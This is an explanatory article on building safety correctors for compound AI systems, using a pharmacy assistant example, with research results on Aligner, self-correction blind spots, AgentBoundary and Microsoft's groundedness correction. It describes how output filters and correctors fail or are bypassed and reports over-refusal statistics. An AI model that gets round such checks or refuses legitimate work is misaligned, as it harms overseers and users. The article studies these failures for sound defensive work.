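# Adding a safety corrector to a compound AI system

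## What a corrector does and the system around it

A safety corrector is a component that rewrites a language model's output when that output is unsafe or wrong. It receives the user's request and the model's answer and returns a revised answer, or it can return the answer unchanged if nothing needs fixing. The model that wrote the answer is called the upstream model, and its uncorrected answer is called the draft. The corrector is usually a language model too, so it can misread a draft, miss an error or add one.

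Correctors are already commercial products. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a documentation page for its Azure cloud service, describes a correction feature, still in preview, that compares a draft with the customer's source documents. In one example, the draft gives a patient's name as Kevin, the source document gives it as Jane, and the service changes the name to Jane. In another, it changes an interest rate from 5% to 4.5%. Both corrections are right only if the source document is right, and Microsoft tells customers to keep their documents accurate and up to date.

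### The system around the model

A corrector only makes sense as part of a larger system. A chatbot with a corrector behind it is a compound AI system, which *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines as a system that does a task with several interacting components, such as models, retrievers and tools. A model on its own is just a statistical predictor of the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. According to *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), a survey of more than 220 papers, further training alone does not produce a compound system, because it only refines the model.

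Zaharia and colleagues give several reasons to combine components even though models keep improving. Engineering can improve results more cheaply than training. In their hypothetical case, tripling the training budget raises the share of programming-contest problems a model solves from 30% to 35%, while sampling many programs from the same model and testing each one might raise it to 80%. A model's knowledge also stops at its training data, so a system has to fetch documents separately if it needs current facts or must keep one user's files from another. Budgets also vary by task, since a code suggestion has to be nearly free, while a correct legal opinion is worth several dollars.

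Their remaining reason is control, and the case for correctors depends on it. Training influences a model, but developers can almost never guarantee that it will avoid a particular behaviour. Filtering the outputs gives them a second chance to block that behaviour. The advantage is real but modest, because the filter comes with no guarantee either. Zaharia and colleagues also warn that a chatbot with a content filter can have security risks that the individual models lack.

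A hypothetical pharmacy assistant illustrates the components. It answers customers' questions about their medicines from the leaflets that come in the box, and it can place refill orders. Suppose a customer asks how many tablets to take and requests another box.

A router first classifies the message and sends it to the part of the system built for that kind of request. Dosage questions and delivery complaints, for example, go to different parts. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* explains that without this separation, tuning the system for one kind of input can make it worse at the others. The router can be a language model or a much simpler classifier.

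The retriever finds the text that the answer should be based on. In the common design that Chen and colleagues describe, software cuts the documents into passages beforehand and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The retriever turns the question into a vector too and returns the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. If it fetches the leaflet for the children's version of the medicine, every later component works from the wrong text.

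The generator is the language model that writes an answer from the question and the retrieved passages. In the pharmacy assistant, the generator is the upstream model, and its answer is the draft.

The refill needs a tool executor because a language model cannot place an order itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model outputs a structured request with the name of a tool and its arguments (here the medicine and the quantity). Ordinary code then runs the operation and passes the result back. Some operations have side effects, meaning that they change something outside the conversation. A wrong refill order is therefore much harder to undo once the code has run than a wrong sentence that the customer has not yet read.

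The orchestrator determines which component runs when. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, where fixed code sets the order of steps, from agents, where a language model picks the next step. The pharmacy assistant is a workflow, so its path is easier to predict than an agent's, which makes it easier to say where a corrector would go.

None of the components described so far checks the draft, so the system also needs a detector and a gate. The detector labels or scores a draft as safe or unsafe but does not rewrite it. The gate is the rule that uses that label or score to release the draft, send it to the corrector or block it.

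### One wrong dose, handled three ways

Suppose a medicine's leaflet allows one tablet twice a day. The generator writes this draft: "Take two tablets twice a day with food. Avoid alcohol, and see a doctor if the pain lasts more than three days." The dose is double the limit, but the rest is sound. The detector flags the draft, and the operator could have set up the system to do any of the following.

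| Treatment | What the customer might read |
|---|---|
| Block | "I can't answer that. Please ask the pharmacist." |
| Regenerate | "Take one tablet in the morning and one in the evening." |
| Correct | "Take one tablet twice a day with food. Avoid alcohol, and see a doctor if the pain lasts more than three days." |

Blocking needs only the detector and the gate. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a detector that takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The developer decides what to do with the verdict. A block keeps the wrong dose from the customer, but it also removes the warning about alcohol and leaves the customer with a box of tablets and no answer. That may be acceptable when the pharmacist is at the counter, but it is less so at two in the morning.

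Regenerating means running the upstream model again on the same request. The new draft in the table has the right dose but has lost the other advice, which can happen when a model starts over. A second run will often correct a random error, but an error that came from the wrong leaflet will probably return because the same leaflet is still in the model's input.

The corrector edits the draft itself, ideally changing only one phrase, because bad drafts are rarely bad all the way through. Microsoft makes the same point about its own service, which marks the segments that the sources don't support, can explain why it flagged them, and then rewrites them. A detector alone can withhold a good answer, but a corrector can make one less useful, wrong or unsafe, for instance by halving a dose that was right. Such a rewrite is called an overcorrection.

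Some direct evidence suggests that rewriting preserves more usefulness than blocking. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tests a component that rewrites an agent's written decision just before the agent acts on it. The agent, itself unchanged, then generates its next action afresh. The rewriter raised usefulness on difficult but legitimate tasks in all ten combinations of models and agent software tested. A method that blocks unsafe tool calls lowered usefulness on those tasks, leaving it below that of both the trained rewriter and an untrained version on all four models where the researchers compared them. However, the rewriter failed to maintain safety on covertly malicious tasks in two of the ten combinations, and its own developers ran the comparison, which covered only one blocking method. These results support trying a corrector where refusals cause serious problems, but they don't show that correcting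 is safer.

### Why not let the model check itself?

The alternative that takes the fewest resources is self-revision, since it needs no second model. The upstream model gets its own draft back with an instruction to look for mistakes, but models are surprisingly bad at this.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how bad by planting identical errors in two places. In one condition the error sat in the model's own unfinished answer, and in the other it sat in the user's message. With "the answer is 3" planted as a model's own reply to 1 + 1, the model simply stopped. With the same words in the user's message, it objected and gave the right sum. Tsui defines the blind spot as

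blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own text ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of problems on which the model still reaches the correct final answer. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages and 40% of those in its own text has a blind spot of 50%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Appending the single word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the ability was there and the models were not using it. Tsui traces this to training data: typical collections of example answers contain almost no cases of a writer noticing an error and turning back.

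Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, with 12 pairings of model and subject. They moved a wrong claim, without changing a byte, from the model's own reasoning into a user message, a tool's response or a stored memory. In the settings where the effect was clear, this raised the rate at which models named and rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. For the two reasoning models, the gains were mostly small or statistically insignificant.

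It would be unwise to rely too heavily on the inference that a corrector does better simply because it processes the draft as someone else's work.

 

The planted errors were mostly ones that the models would not have made. When Tsui took errors that the models had made themselves and presented them from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In the role-swapping experiment, the final answers did not improve, because models often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong claim. A pharmacy customer reads only the final answer. So a second model probably needs something that the upstream model lacked, such as the correct leaflet passage or training on examples of corrections.

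*Aligner* (Ji, Chen et al., 2024) compared a small, separately trained corrector with two ways of prompting models to revise their own answers. The corrector did better in six of eight comparisons. On GPT-4, self-critique raised helpfulness more (27% against 17%), but the corrector did better on harmlessness (27% against 15%).

### Retraining, and when a corrector is worth having

Retraining addresses the cause of bad drafts by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that fewer bad drafts appear in future. It doesn't fix a draft that is already on its way to the customer. A corrector repairs drafts one at a time, for as long as the system runs, without changing the weights.

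When an operator can retrain the model and the problem is stable, retraining is a good option because it adds no extra component to every answer. However, it is expensive, and Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* that safety training can interfere with skills such as mathematics and tool calling unless developers balance the training data carefully. Researchers call this loss of skill an alignment tax.

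Many operators cannot change the weights of the model they use. A pharmacy chain that rents its model through an API, for example, can only send requests and receive text. It can still use a corrector, which needs only the request and the model's draft response. Ji and colleagues built their corrector with this situation in mind.

Another common reason to add a corrector is that rules change. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a medicine this week, retraining the upstream model for that one change would make little sense. But a corrector helps only if it is quick to update, and one that learned the old limit in training would need retraining too, though on a smaller scale. Supplying the rules as text at the moment of use avoids this. OpenAI does so with its internal detector and reports that it can update a policy in production in less time than retraining a classifier would take.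 A corrector that works from the medicine's current leaflet has the same advantage.

Campbell and colleagues also note that what counts as a risk depends on culture, regulation and geopolitics. They build separate correctors for different harms, so an operator can add or remove one without retraining the base model, although the router that picks among the correctors needs some minor retraining. A pharmacy chain in two countries could use the same upstream model in both, with different correctors after it.

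An operator with access to the model's inner workings can also steer the text while the model is writing it. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) compares steering with correction on models that take images as well as text. The corrector was GPT-4o, which received the image, the request and the draft, with instructions to keep a safe draft and rewrite an unsafe one. Correction improved on the unaided model, but steering did better on safety and led to fewer refusals. This corrector was a prompted general model with one attempt, so a purpose-built one might close some of the gap. Even so, the result is a reason for anyone who runs their own model not to treat correction as the default.

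The operator can also leave the corrector out. Anthropic advises developers to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves outcomes. If most of the pharmacy assistant's wrong doses come from the retriever fetching the wrong leaflet, the operator should fix the retriever first.

### The pharmacy assistant in numbers

All the figures below are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. They don't describe any real pharmacy, model or product.

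| Quantity | Value | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a harmful error | 2% | all drafts |
| Harmful errors that the detector catches | 90% | drafts with a harmful error |
| False alarms from the detector | 1% | sound drafts |
| Successful repairs | 80% | bad drafts that the corrector receives |
| Harmful errors that the corrector introduces | 3% | sound drafts that the corrector receives |
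| Length of a draft | 160 tokens | each draft |
| Writing speed of the upstream model | 80 tokens a second | each draft |
| Writing speed of the corrector | 160 tokens a second | each rewrite |

A harmful error is one that could injure a customer who acted on it, such as a dose above the leaflet's limit. A clumsy sentence does not count. A draft is bad if it contains a harmful error and sound otherwise.

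The percentages in the right-hand column have different bases. The 3% applies only to sound drafts that reach the corrector, so the number of customers it affects depends on how many sound drafts the gate sends there. The example also assumes that the corrector repairs 80% of bad drafts whether or not the detector would have flagged them. That is unlikely to hold in real systems, because subtle errors that the detector misses may well be harder for the corrector to repair too.

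## Building the corrector

The pharmacy example assumes a corrector that repairs 80% of the bad drafts it receives and damages 3% of the sound ones. How close a real corrector comes to those figures depends largely on its training examples. The usual method comes from Ji and colleagues, who collected answers from language models, had people or stronger models improve them, and trained a small model, which they named Aligner, to turn the original answers into the improved ones.

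*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes an earlier method, Self-Correction, which trained separate correctors for narrow jobs such as making text less toxic. In the Self-Correction work, a corrector trained on one model's drafts worked on a larger model's drafts about as well as a newly trained corrector, which matters to anyone whose upstream model changes often.

### Where the training examples come from

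Each of Aligner's training examples consists of the user's request x, the original answer y_o and the corrected answer y_c. Ji and colleagues started with about 27,000 requests from public collections and had a range of open models answer them, which gave 57,000 pairs of request and answer. GPT-4 then wrote corrections for 43% of the pairs, paid annotators wrote them for 27%, and Llama2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, wrote them for 7%. The researchers left an answer alone if it already met their principles, which probably accounts for the remaining 23%.

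The annotators first wrote a harmless answer and then a version that was helpful as well. The two models had stricter instructions to make as few changes as possible, return harmless answers unchanged and add no outside information. The last rule suits insults and dangerous instructions, where the repair is mostly deletion, but not a wrong dose, because the corrector needs a source for the right one. A pharmacy's training examples would need a fourth part, the leaflet passage, or the corrector would have to memorise the doses.

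Corrections take a lot of work to write, so Campbell and colleagues took them from public datasets that contain a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question. They used the unsafe answer as the draft and the safe one as the correction, which gave them between 17,000 and 47,000 training examples per dataset. But the safe answer isn't an edit of the unsafe one. In an example from HarmfulQA, a dataset of harmful questions, the draft begins to explain how to manipulate someone, and the "correction" just offers help and asks what the user wants to know. A corrector trained on such pairs learns to replace drafts, which is close to regenerating them. This may be one reason the trained correctors did only about as well in the tests as the same base models (IBM's Granite 3.3) given just a prompt.

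In Self-Correction, a model wrote many answers to each request, a scoring function rated them, and the developers paired weaker answers with better ones to train the corrector. This works where a program can do the scoring, for instance by comparing the dose in an answer with the dose in the leaflet.

### Learning to copy first

Most drafts need no correction (98% are sound in the pharmacy), so a corrector that edits everything it sees will do a lot of damage. To avoid this, Ji and colleagues first trained the corrector to copy, using examples in which the corrected answer was identical to the original, and then trained it on real corrections. They tried using 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the data for this warm-up. The warm-up improved the final results, though they found the best share hard to determine.

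The researchers found a direction in the trained corrector's internal activations that tracks how heavily it edits. Shifting the activations along that direction changed the output, from a verbatim copy at one extreme to a much heavier rewrite than usual at the other. The amount of editing (tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the draft) rose almost linearly with the strength of the shift.

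The corrector still sometimes fails to copy a draft that was fine. In one of the paper's examples, a user is proud of having built a shelf from odd parts. The draft congratulates the user and offers help with any concerns about the shelf's stability. The corrector keeps most of this, but it makes the response slightly unsafe by replacing the mention of stability with an assurance that the shelf will be sturdy. The rewrite also ends in a long, ungrammatical sentence.

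*AgentBoundary* shows how much this kind of training can help. Its rewriter of agents' decisions, built on the open model Qwen3-14B, was trained on examples of sound decisions to leave alone, unsafe ones to redirect, and needless refusals to reverse. Without that training, the same setup cut GPT-5.5's safety on covertly malicious tasks from 99.5% to 87.6%. With it, safety stayed at 99.5%, and the share of risky-looking but legitimate tasks that GPT-5.5 completed rose from 28.7% to 57.8%. An existing corrector built mainly for safety scored 99.7% on safety but raised completion only to 32.6%. That corrector was half the size, which may explain some of the difference, but correctors do seem to get good at whatever their examples show. Even with the trained rewriter, GPT-5.5's safety over all tasks, including the overtly harmful ones, fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

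### The loss and the bound behind it

Training Aligner means minimising the loss

L = −log μ(y_c | y_o, x),

averaged over all the examples. Here μ(y_c | y_o, x) is the probability that the corrector assigns to the reference correction when its input contains the request and the draft. The loss is zero if that probability is 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the draft added to the input, and Ji and colleagues had to change only one line of a standard training program.

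The loss concerns the corrector alone, but the customer gets the output of two models in a row. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the upstream model writes the draft y. The probability that the whole system ends up with y_c is then a sum over every draft that the upstream model might have written:

π′(y_c | x) = Σ_y μ(y_c | y, x) π(y | x).

Nobody can compute this sum in practice, because there are far too many possible drafts. But none of its terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. Keeping only the term for the draft in the training example gives

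π′(y_c | x) ≥ μ(y_c | y_o, x) π(y_o | x).

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum and reverses the inequality:

−log π′(y_c | x) ≤ −log μ(y_c | y_o, x) − log π(y_o | x).

The left side is the loss of the whole system, which the operator wants to reduce. The last term on the right depends only on the upstream model, so training the corrector can't change it. Reducing the rest of the right side, L, lowers an upper bound on the system's loss and doesn't require access to the upstream model's weights or probabilities.

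A lower ceiling doesn't guarantee a lower loss, though. Suppose that only two drafts are possible in the pharmacy, a right one (98%) and a wrong one (2%), and that every draft goes to the corrector. The system then gives the right answer with probability

0.97 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.02 ≈ 0.967.

The true value of 0.967 is already worse than the upstream model alone, so it matters which drafts the corrector receives. For a training example with the wrong draft, the bound keeps only the second term and guarantees 0.016. Suppose further training on wrong drafts raises successful repairs from 80% to 90% but also raises the share of sound drafts the corrector damages from 3% to 10%. The loss on the wrong-draft examples falls and the guaranteed value rises from 0.016 to 0.018, but the true value drops from 0.967 to 0.90. Including copying examples in training protects against this because the loss then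 covers sound drafts too.

The bound also holds for any upstream model that could have written y_o, however improbable. So it can't explain why a corrector trained on drafts from small open models should work on drafts from GPT-4. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) argues that Aligner's dependence on a draft makes it risky on inputs unlike its training data. The loss also treats the reference correction as right by definition. If an annotator misreads the leaflet, training moves the corrector towards the same mistake.

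### Results on 11 upstream models

Ji and colleagues trained Aligner in three sizes, with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and used each one to correct the answers of 11 upstream models without retraining it. The upstream models ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. The tests used emotional conversations, dialogue summaries, two sets of harmful or provocative questions (BeaverTails and HarmfulQA) and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

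GPT-4 compared each original answer with its correction, and crowdworkers then checked the verdicts. The score is a net win rate:

ω = (wins − losses) ÷ (wins + losses + draws).

If the correction is better on 350 of 700 prompts, worse on 210 and equal on 140, the score is 20%. A gain of 28% in harmlessness is therefore the difference between wins and losses as a share of all prompts, not a 28% drop in harmful answers. GPT-4's instructions discouraged it from declaring a draw, so a correction could score a win over a draft that was already harmless.

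The table gives net win rates for the 7-billion-parameter corrector on the two safety datasets.

| Upstream model | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Helpfulness, HarmfulQA | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.6% | 25.8% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| Claude 2 | 58.4% | 30.3% | 69.4% | 42.1% |
| Alpaca-7B | 34.9% | 47.0% | 38.2% | 70.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | 51.0% | 55.9% | −1.0% | 33.6% |
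| Llama2-7B-Chat | 19.9% | 7.4% | −5.7% | 22.1% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 5.2% | 2.4% | −6.6% | 4.1% |
| Average of all 11 | 27.6% | 21.2% | 16.1% | 26.4% |

The paper's abstract gives this corrector an average helpfulness gain of 68.9%, while the results section gives 21.9%. Both figures are calculated correctly, but they average different columns. The 68.9% is the mean of 82.5% for empathy in the emotional conversations and 55.2% for reasoning in the dialogue summaries. The 21.9% is the mean of the two helpfulness averages in the table, 27.6% and 16.1%. The lower figure is the better one to use when building a safety corrector because it measures whether answers stay useful when the questions are dangerous.

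Helpfulness on HarmfulQA fell for three of the 11 models. The largest drop was 6.6%, for Llama2-70B-Chat, but even that may be due to chance, which can move a net win rate on 700 prompts by up to about seven points. Chance can't explain the 21.3% gain from the smallest corrector on the same test with the same upstream model, so a bigger corrector isn't reliably better. The difference in base model may be part of the reason, since the smallest corrector was built on Google's Gemma and the larger two on Llama 2.

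The judging also has weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote 43% of the training corrections and then helped grade the results, so it may have favoured its own style. The crowdworkers who checked its grades saw its reasoning first. A separate double-blind comparison by people, covering the smallest corrector and four upstream models, came within four points of GPT-4's scores, which is reassuring. A bigger worry is that the judges may have scored some answers as more helpful simply because they were longer. Corrections more than tripled the average length of Claude 2's answers, and Claude 2 has the largest helpfulness gains in the table. Corrections shortened the answers of all three models that lost helpfulness.

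The TruthfulQA result is probably the most relevant to the pharmacy, because a wrong dose is a factual error. The average gain on that benchmark was only 4.0%, and all three sizes of corrector made GPT-4's answers slightly worse. That is roughly what one would expect from a corrector trained on examples whose writers had to avoid outside information.

Aligner's advantage over self-critique was greatest where the upstream model was weak. On Alpaca2-7B, Aligner improved harmlessness by 58.9%, against 24.1% for the better of the two self-revision prompts. On Beaver-7B, self-critique reduced harmlessness by 11.6% on balance, while Aligner improved it by 9.0%. But on Llama2-13B-Chat, a self-revision prompt improved harmlessness by 27.4%, against 19.5% for Aligner. Across eight open models, Aligner also did better on BeaverTails than generating ten answers and keeping the best, by an average of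 12% in helpfulness and 15% in harmlessness.

### Few tests on current models

All of those upstream models are now old, and few researchers have tested correctors on newer ones. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the pharmacy's situation. The team collected answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 to 1,250 hand-written prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's content filter flagged 120 of the answers, and the system sent those to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, instead of blocking them. Qwen3-4B had no extra training, but its prompts were optimised for that filter.

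Of the 120 rewrites, 117 passed the filter, and human reviewers found all 117 safe and relevant. With so few cases, the true failure rate could still be about 2.5%. The share of conversations that ended in a safe, relevant answer rose from 85.7% to 95.0%. Versions that used the far larger GPT-5 as the rewriter produced results in the same narrow range, so a small model was enough for this job.

However, many of these rewrites were refusals. In a review of 109, 37 gave substantive answers and 72 declined the request with some reference to its topic. The refusals cut the text from an average of 326 words to 61. A refusal may be the best response to a harmful request, but some rewrites of answers related to self-harm left out information about where to get help in a crisis. Similarly, a rewrite for the pharmacy could correct the dose but drop the warning about alcohol.

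The other recent correctors suit the pharmacy less well. *AgentBoundary* tested current models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3, but its corrector edits an agent's decisions, not the answers that people read. Campbell and colleagues trained theirs to edit answers, but the drafts came from older public datasets. None of these studies puts a corrector trained to edit answers behind a current model, so it's unknown how much of Aligner's gain would remain there. Better upstream models leave fewer errors to repair and more sound drafts that a corrector can damage.

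### Other ways to correct

The quickest corrector to build is a general model with a prompt. *MirrorGuard* (2026), which trains a corrector for agents that operate computers, used this approach as a baseline. It prompted a large open model to repeat a safe thought word for word, to rewrite an unsafe one so that it still served the user's goal, and to output nothing else. An operator can change such a prompt in minutes. However, an untrained corrector can make a safe system less safe, as the drop to 87.6% in *AgentBoundary* shows.

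The operator can also return feedback to the upstream model and let it rewrite the draft. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes the general scheme. A critic receives the request x and the draft y and produces feedback c, which can be a score or a comment. A refiner then receives x, y and c and writes the new answer. If the upstream model acts as the refiner, the operator doesn't have to train a separate one, and the stronger model does the harder job. The drawbacks are the same as for regenerating a draft.

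The evidence against self-revision doesn't rule this out, because the feedback comes from outside the model. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) cites several earlier papers for the conclusion that models need external feedback to correct themselves. So the critic's message should contain something the upstream model lacked or overlooked, such as "The leaflet allows one tablet twice a day, and the draft says two." A message like "check your answer for mistakes" gives it almost no feedback. A separate corrector can use guidance too. When Ji and colleagues told their corrector to prioritise helpfulness, its rewrites of GPT-4's answers had a net win rate of 21.7% over those it produced without the instruction.

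Some methods correct the output before a full draft exists. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects one sentence at a time as the upstream model writes. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) adjusts the scores of the possible next tokens instead of rewriting text. It uses a small module that takes the last internal state of a frozen model, Gemma 4 E2B, as input. Training penalizes departures from the original model on inputs that it already handles correctly, which serves the same purpose as Aligner's warm-up on copying. This method avoids generating the answer twice, but only operators with access to the model's internals can use it.

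#### Replacing only the risky words

A corrector that rewrites the whole answer can damage any part of it. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, limit the edit to the words that make a text look unsafe. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, is a masked diffusion model, meaning that it fills in hidden words anywhere in a text using the context on both sides. It scores a text x by how much better the label "unsafe" explains the words than the label "safe" does:

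s = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe).

A positive score means the text is unsafe. To find the words responsible, the system hides one token at a time and recalculates the score. It then hides the tokens whose removal lowers the score most and has the model fill the gaps as if the text were labeled "safe". A second model evaluates the result, and the cycle repeats until the text passes or the system reaches a limit on edits.

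The researchers tested this on users' prompts, not models' answers, and call it a proof of concept. At the highest limit, the judge accepted 99% of the rewrites on XSTest (a set of test prompts), 55% on ToxicChat (real chatbot conversations) and 17% on an OpenAI moderation dataset. The paper gives the average as 60.7%, but the mean of those three figures is 57.0%. Either average obscures how widely the results varied between datasets.

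The judge may also accept text that is no longer useful. In the paper's example, the system turned "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" into "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe", which is harmless but is a different request.

The method's advantages are that it leaves every word outside the gaps unchanged and lets an operator see which words triggered the edit. It would suit slurs, threats or leaked names, where the danger is in particular words. The pharmacy's wrong dose is different, because "two tablets" looks no more dangerous than "one tablet" unless the model also has the leaflet. Filling gaps also can't easily add a missing warning, because there is no word to replace.

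#### Rules and code

Ordinary code is often the best corrector for text in a fixed format. For example, a refill order has a field for the medicine and a field for the quantity, so a few lines of code can compare the quantity with the permitted maximum. Code gives the same result every time, takes almost no compute and doesn't change the other fields. Developers can test it on every quantity the field accepts.

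Code is better at finding a violation than at choosing the repair. If an order is for 30 boxes and the limit is three, code could lower the number to three, but the customer may have wanted 30 tablets, which is one box. Asking the customer is safer than guessing. Code also handles free text poorly, where a dose might be written as "a couple in the morning and the same at night".

Judgements that depend on context are much harder to write down than a limit on boxes. The blocking method in *AgentBoundary* checks each tool call with a guard program that a model writes. With GPT-5.5, it achieved 99.9% safety on covertly malicious tasks, but completion of legitimate tasks that looked risky fell from 28.7% to 18.2%. Those tasks depended on who had permission to do what.

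#### What the pharmacy could build

The pharmacy would probably do best with a mixture of methods. Code can check refill orders from the first day. For the answers, a prompted model with the leaflet in its input is a reasonable start, as long as the operator measures how often it makes good drafts worse. Pharmacists who review its rewrites would gradually produce the examples needed to train a corrector. Those examples could later help retrain the upstream model if the operator gains access to its weights.

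The smallest training set that Ji and colleagues tried had 20,000 examples. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would have to write a million answers to produce that many bad drafts. Planting wrong doses in sound answers would be much faster, but Tsui's experiments suggest that models catch planted errors far more easily than real ones. A corrector trained only on planted errors could look excellent in testing and still miss the upstream model's real mistakes.

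## Choosing where in the pipeline to correct

A corrector's position determines which content it can repair and which actions it can still prevent. The pharmacy assistant retrieves a leaflet, writes an answer and places an order, and it may also save a note about the customer for next time. The operator could add a correction at any of five points in this process.

### Five possible positions

A corrector placed right after retrieval has the customer's question and the retrieved passages, but no draft yet. It can therefore repair only the evidence, for instance by discarding the children's leaflet and fetching the adult one. This prevents every error that the wrong leaflet would have caused, including a wrong order, but the generator can still misread the right leaflet.

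A corrector placed after the generator can compare the draft with the question and the leaflet. Nothing has left the system yet, so the corrector can keep a wrong dose from reaching the customer. It can also stop a wrong order if it receives the proposed order and the executor waits for the corrector. Later components can still introduce errors. If another model shortens the corrected answer to fit a text message, it may drop "twice a day". An agent that keeps working after the correction may write a new draft that never goes through the corrector.

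Just before a tool call is the last chance to prevent a side effect. A corrector at this point needs the tool's name, its arguments and the request that led to the call. If the software resends the original arguments after a network error, the retry can undo the correction, so the corrector should sit directly in front of the executor, where every call, including retries, has to pass through it.

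The corrector can check a proposed note against the conversation and the leaflet before the system saves it to memory. If the system saves "takes two tablets twice a day" from a bad draft, the error can return in a conversation next month, even if the retriever and the generator both work perfectly. Correcting the note prevents that, but another component may save its own summary of the uncorrected draft, and a correct note goes out of date when a doctor changes the dose.

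A corrector that runs just before the user sees the answer can read the finished text, including whatever formatting, translation and tool results have added. It can catch mistakes from every earlier component, but it runs too late to stop actions the system has already taken, such as placing an order or writing to memory. It may also lack the sources behind the text, such as a leaflet, because components often pass on the text without them. Little can undo the correction in the current reply, but the error can come back in the next one if the conversation history still contains the uncorrected draft.

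The pharmacy probably needs a text corrector after the last component that changes the wording, and a separate check directly before the executor. Correctors at all five points would add delay and create more chances to damage text that was already fine.

### TorchOpera's three nodes

Han, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *TorchOpera*, describe a compound system built around detection, grounding and repair. A request passes through these steps:

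1. The detection node screens the request and rejects it if it looks unsafe.
2. The grounding node finds relevant text in a database and adds it to the request.
3. The upstream model writes a draft.
4. The detection node checks the draft for claims that the retrieved text doesn't support, and explains any that it finds.
5. The repair node fixes easy problems with short programs called wrappers. Harder ones go back to the grounding node, which builds a new prompt and asks the upstream model again.

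The system would probably send a wrong dose down the harder route and regenerate the answer instead of correcting it. The check in step 4 covers only unsupported claims, because the developers expected established models to produce little toxic text.

The researchers tested the nodes separately. The request detector was 87.7% accurate, about the same as OpenAI's moderation service, but it caught only 62.4% of unsafe requests (OpenAI's caught 57.3%). The detector for unsupported claims was 92.8% accurate.

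The grounding tests are the most useful for the pharmacy because two of the three datasets were conversations between doctors and patients. The researchers rephrased the original questions and measured how often the search returned the matching record. On the harder medical dataset, the right record came first 56% of the time when the index covered whole records and 78% when it covered only the questions. The questions-only index returned the right record in the top ten results 96% of the time. This suggests that a check after retrieval could be worthwhile, because the right passage is often among the results but not at the top.

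Han, Hu and colleagues tested only one repair, which was adding a warning about unsafe or broken web links. The wrapper found every link and judged 83.3% of them correctly, in an average of 1.06 seconds. The best of five language models judged 54.2% correctly and took 9.1 seconds. The test used only 15 records from each of two datasets and did not include rewriting false claims. The paper's October 2024 revision (Han, Hu et al., 2024) leaves out the experiments, although its abstract still mentions them.

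A successor system, described in *Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025), fills part of this gap by replacing the upstream model's second attempt with a trained corrector. The corrector receives the question, the retrieved text, the flawed answer and the detector's explanation of the flaw. In a test on 100 records, it fixed 80.7% of the flawed answers, which happens to be close to the pharmacy's invented 80%. However, the errors came from a public dataset of made-up mistakes, and another model judged the repairs. The new detector for unsupported claims scored 78%, well below the earlier 92.8%, and the paper doesn't explain the drop. Neither paper measures how many errors get through the whole system to the user.

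### A product that corrects text

Microsoft's groundedness correction works between the generator and the user. According to *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), the post that announced the service, each unsupported sentence triggers a new request to a language model. If the source documents contain related material, the model rewrites the sentence to match them. If they don't, the service may delete the sentence.

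Deletion could be a problem for the pharmacy. If the retriever returns only the leaflet's passage on dosage, the service might remove the draft's warning about alcohol, which is true but not supported by that passage. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reported at the launch that Microsoft promised better agreement with the source documents, but not perfect accuracy.

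The feature is still available but apparently unfinished. In May 2026, some 20 months after the announcement, Microsoft's documentation described it as an English-only preview. The documentation gives worked examples but no success rate. In November 2026, Microsoft's product page, now titled Foundry Safety, still advertised a service that identifies and corrects unsupported output.

The built-in guardrails in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for models and agents, are a separate feature and don't rewrite anything. They can scan the user's input, a proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output, but not a write to memory. When they detect a risk in an agent's work, they block that work. As of June 2026, their groundedness check didn't work for agents.

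An agent's guardrail completely overrides the one on its model. In Microsoft's example, the model has a control for violent content, but the agent's own control covers only input and output, so the agent's tool calls go unscanned. An operator who adds a check to the model therefore has to make sure that the agent's guardrail includes it.

### Why correcting text does not correct actions

The tool executor reads only the model's tool call, not its reply to the customer. If the model drafts a reply promising 30 boxes and a tool call ordering 30, a text corrector can change the reply to one box, but the pharmacy will still send 30. The correction makes things worse, because the customer no longer has a chance to spot the mistake.

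Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested how much checks on text and checks on tool calls reduce unsafe actions. They wrote 400 scenarios involving financial transactions, healthcare data, email, files and databases, and system administration. Three annotators agreed on which actions were safe. Four models then ran every scenario under four conditions:

- no check at all;
- a check on the model's text, which decided whether the tool could run;
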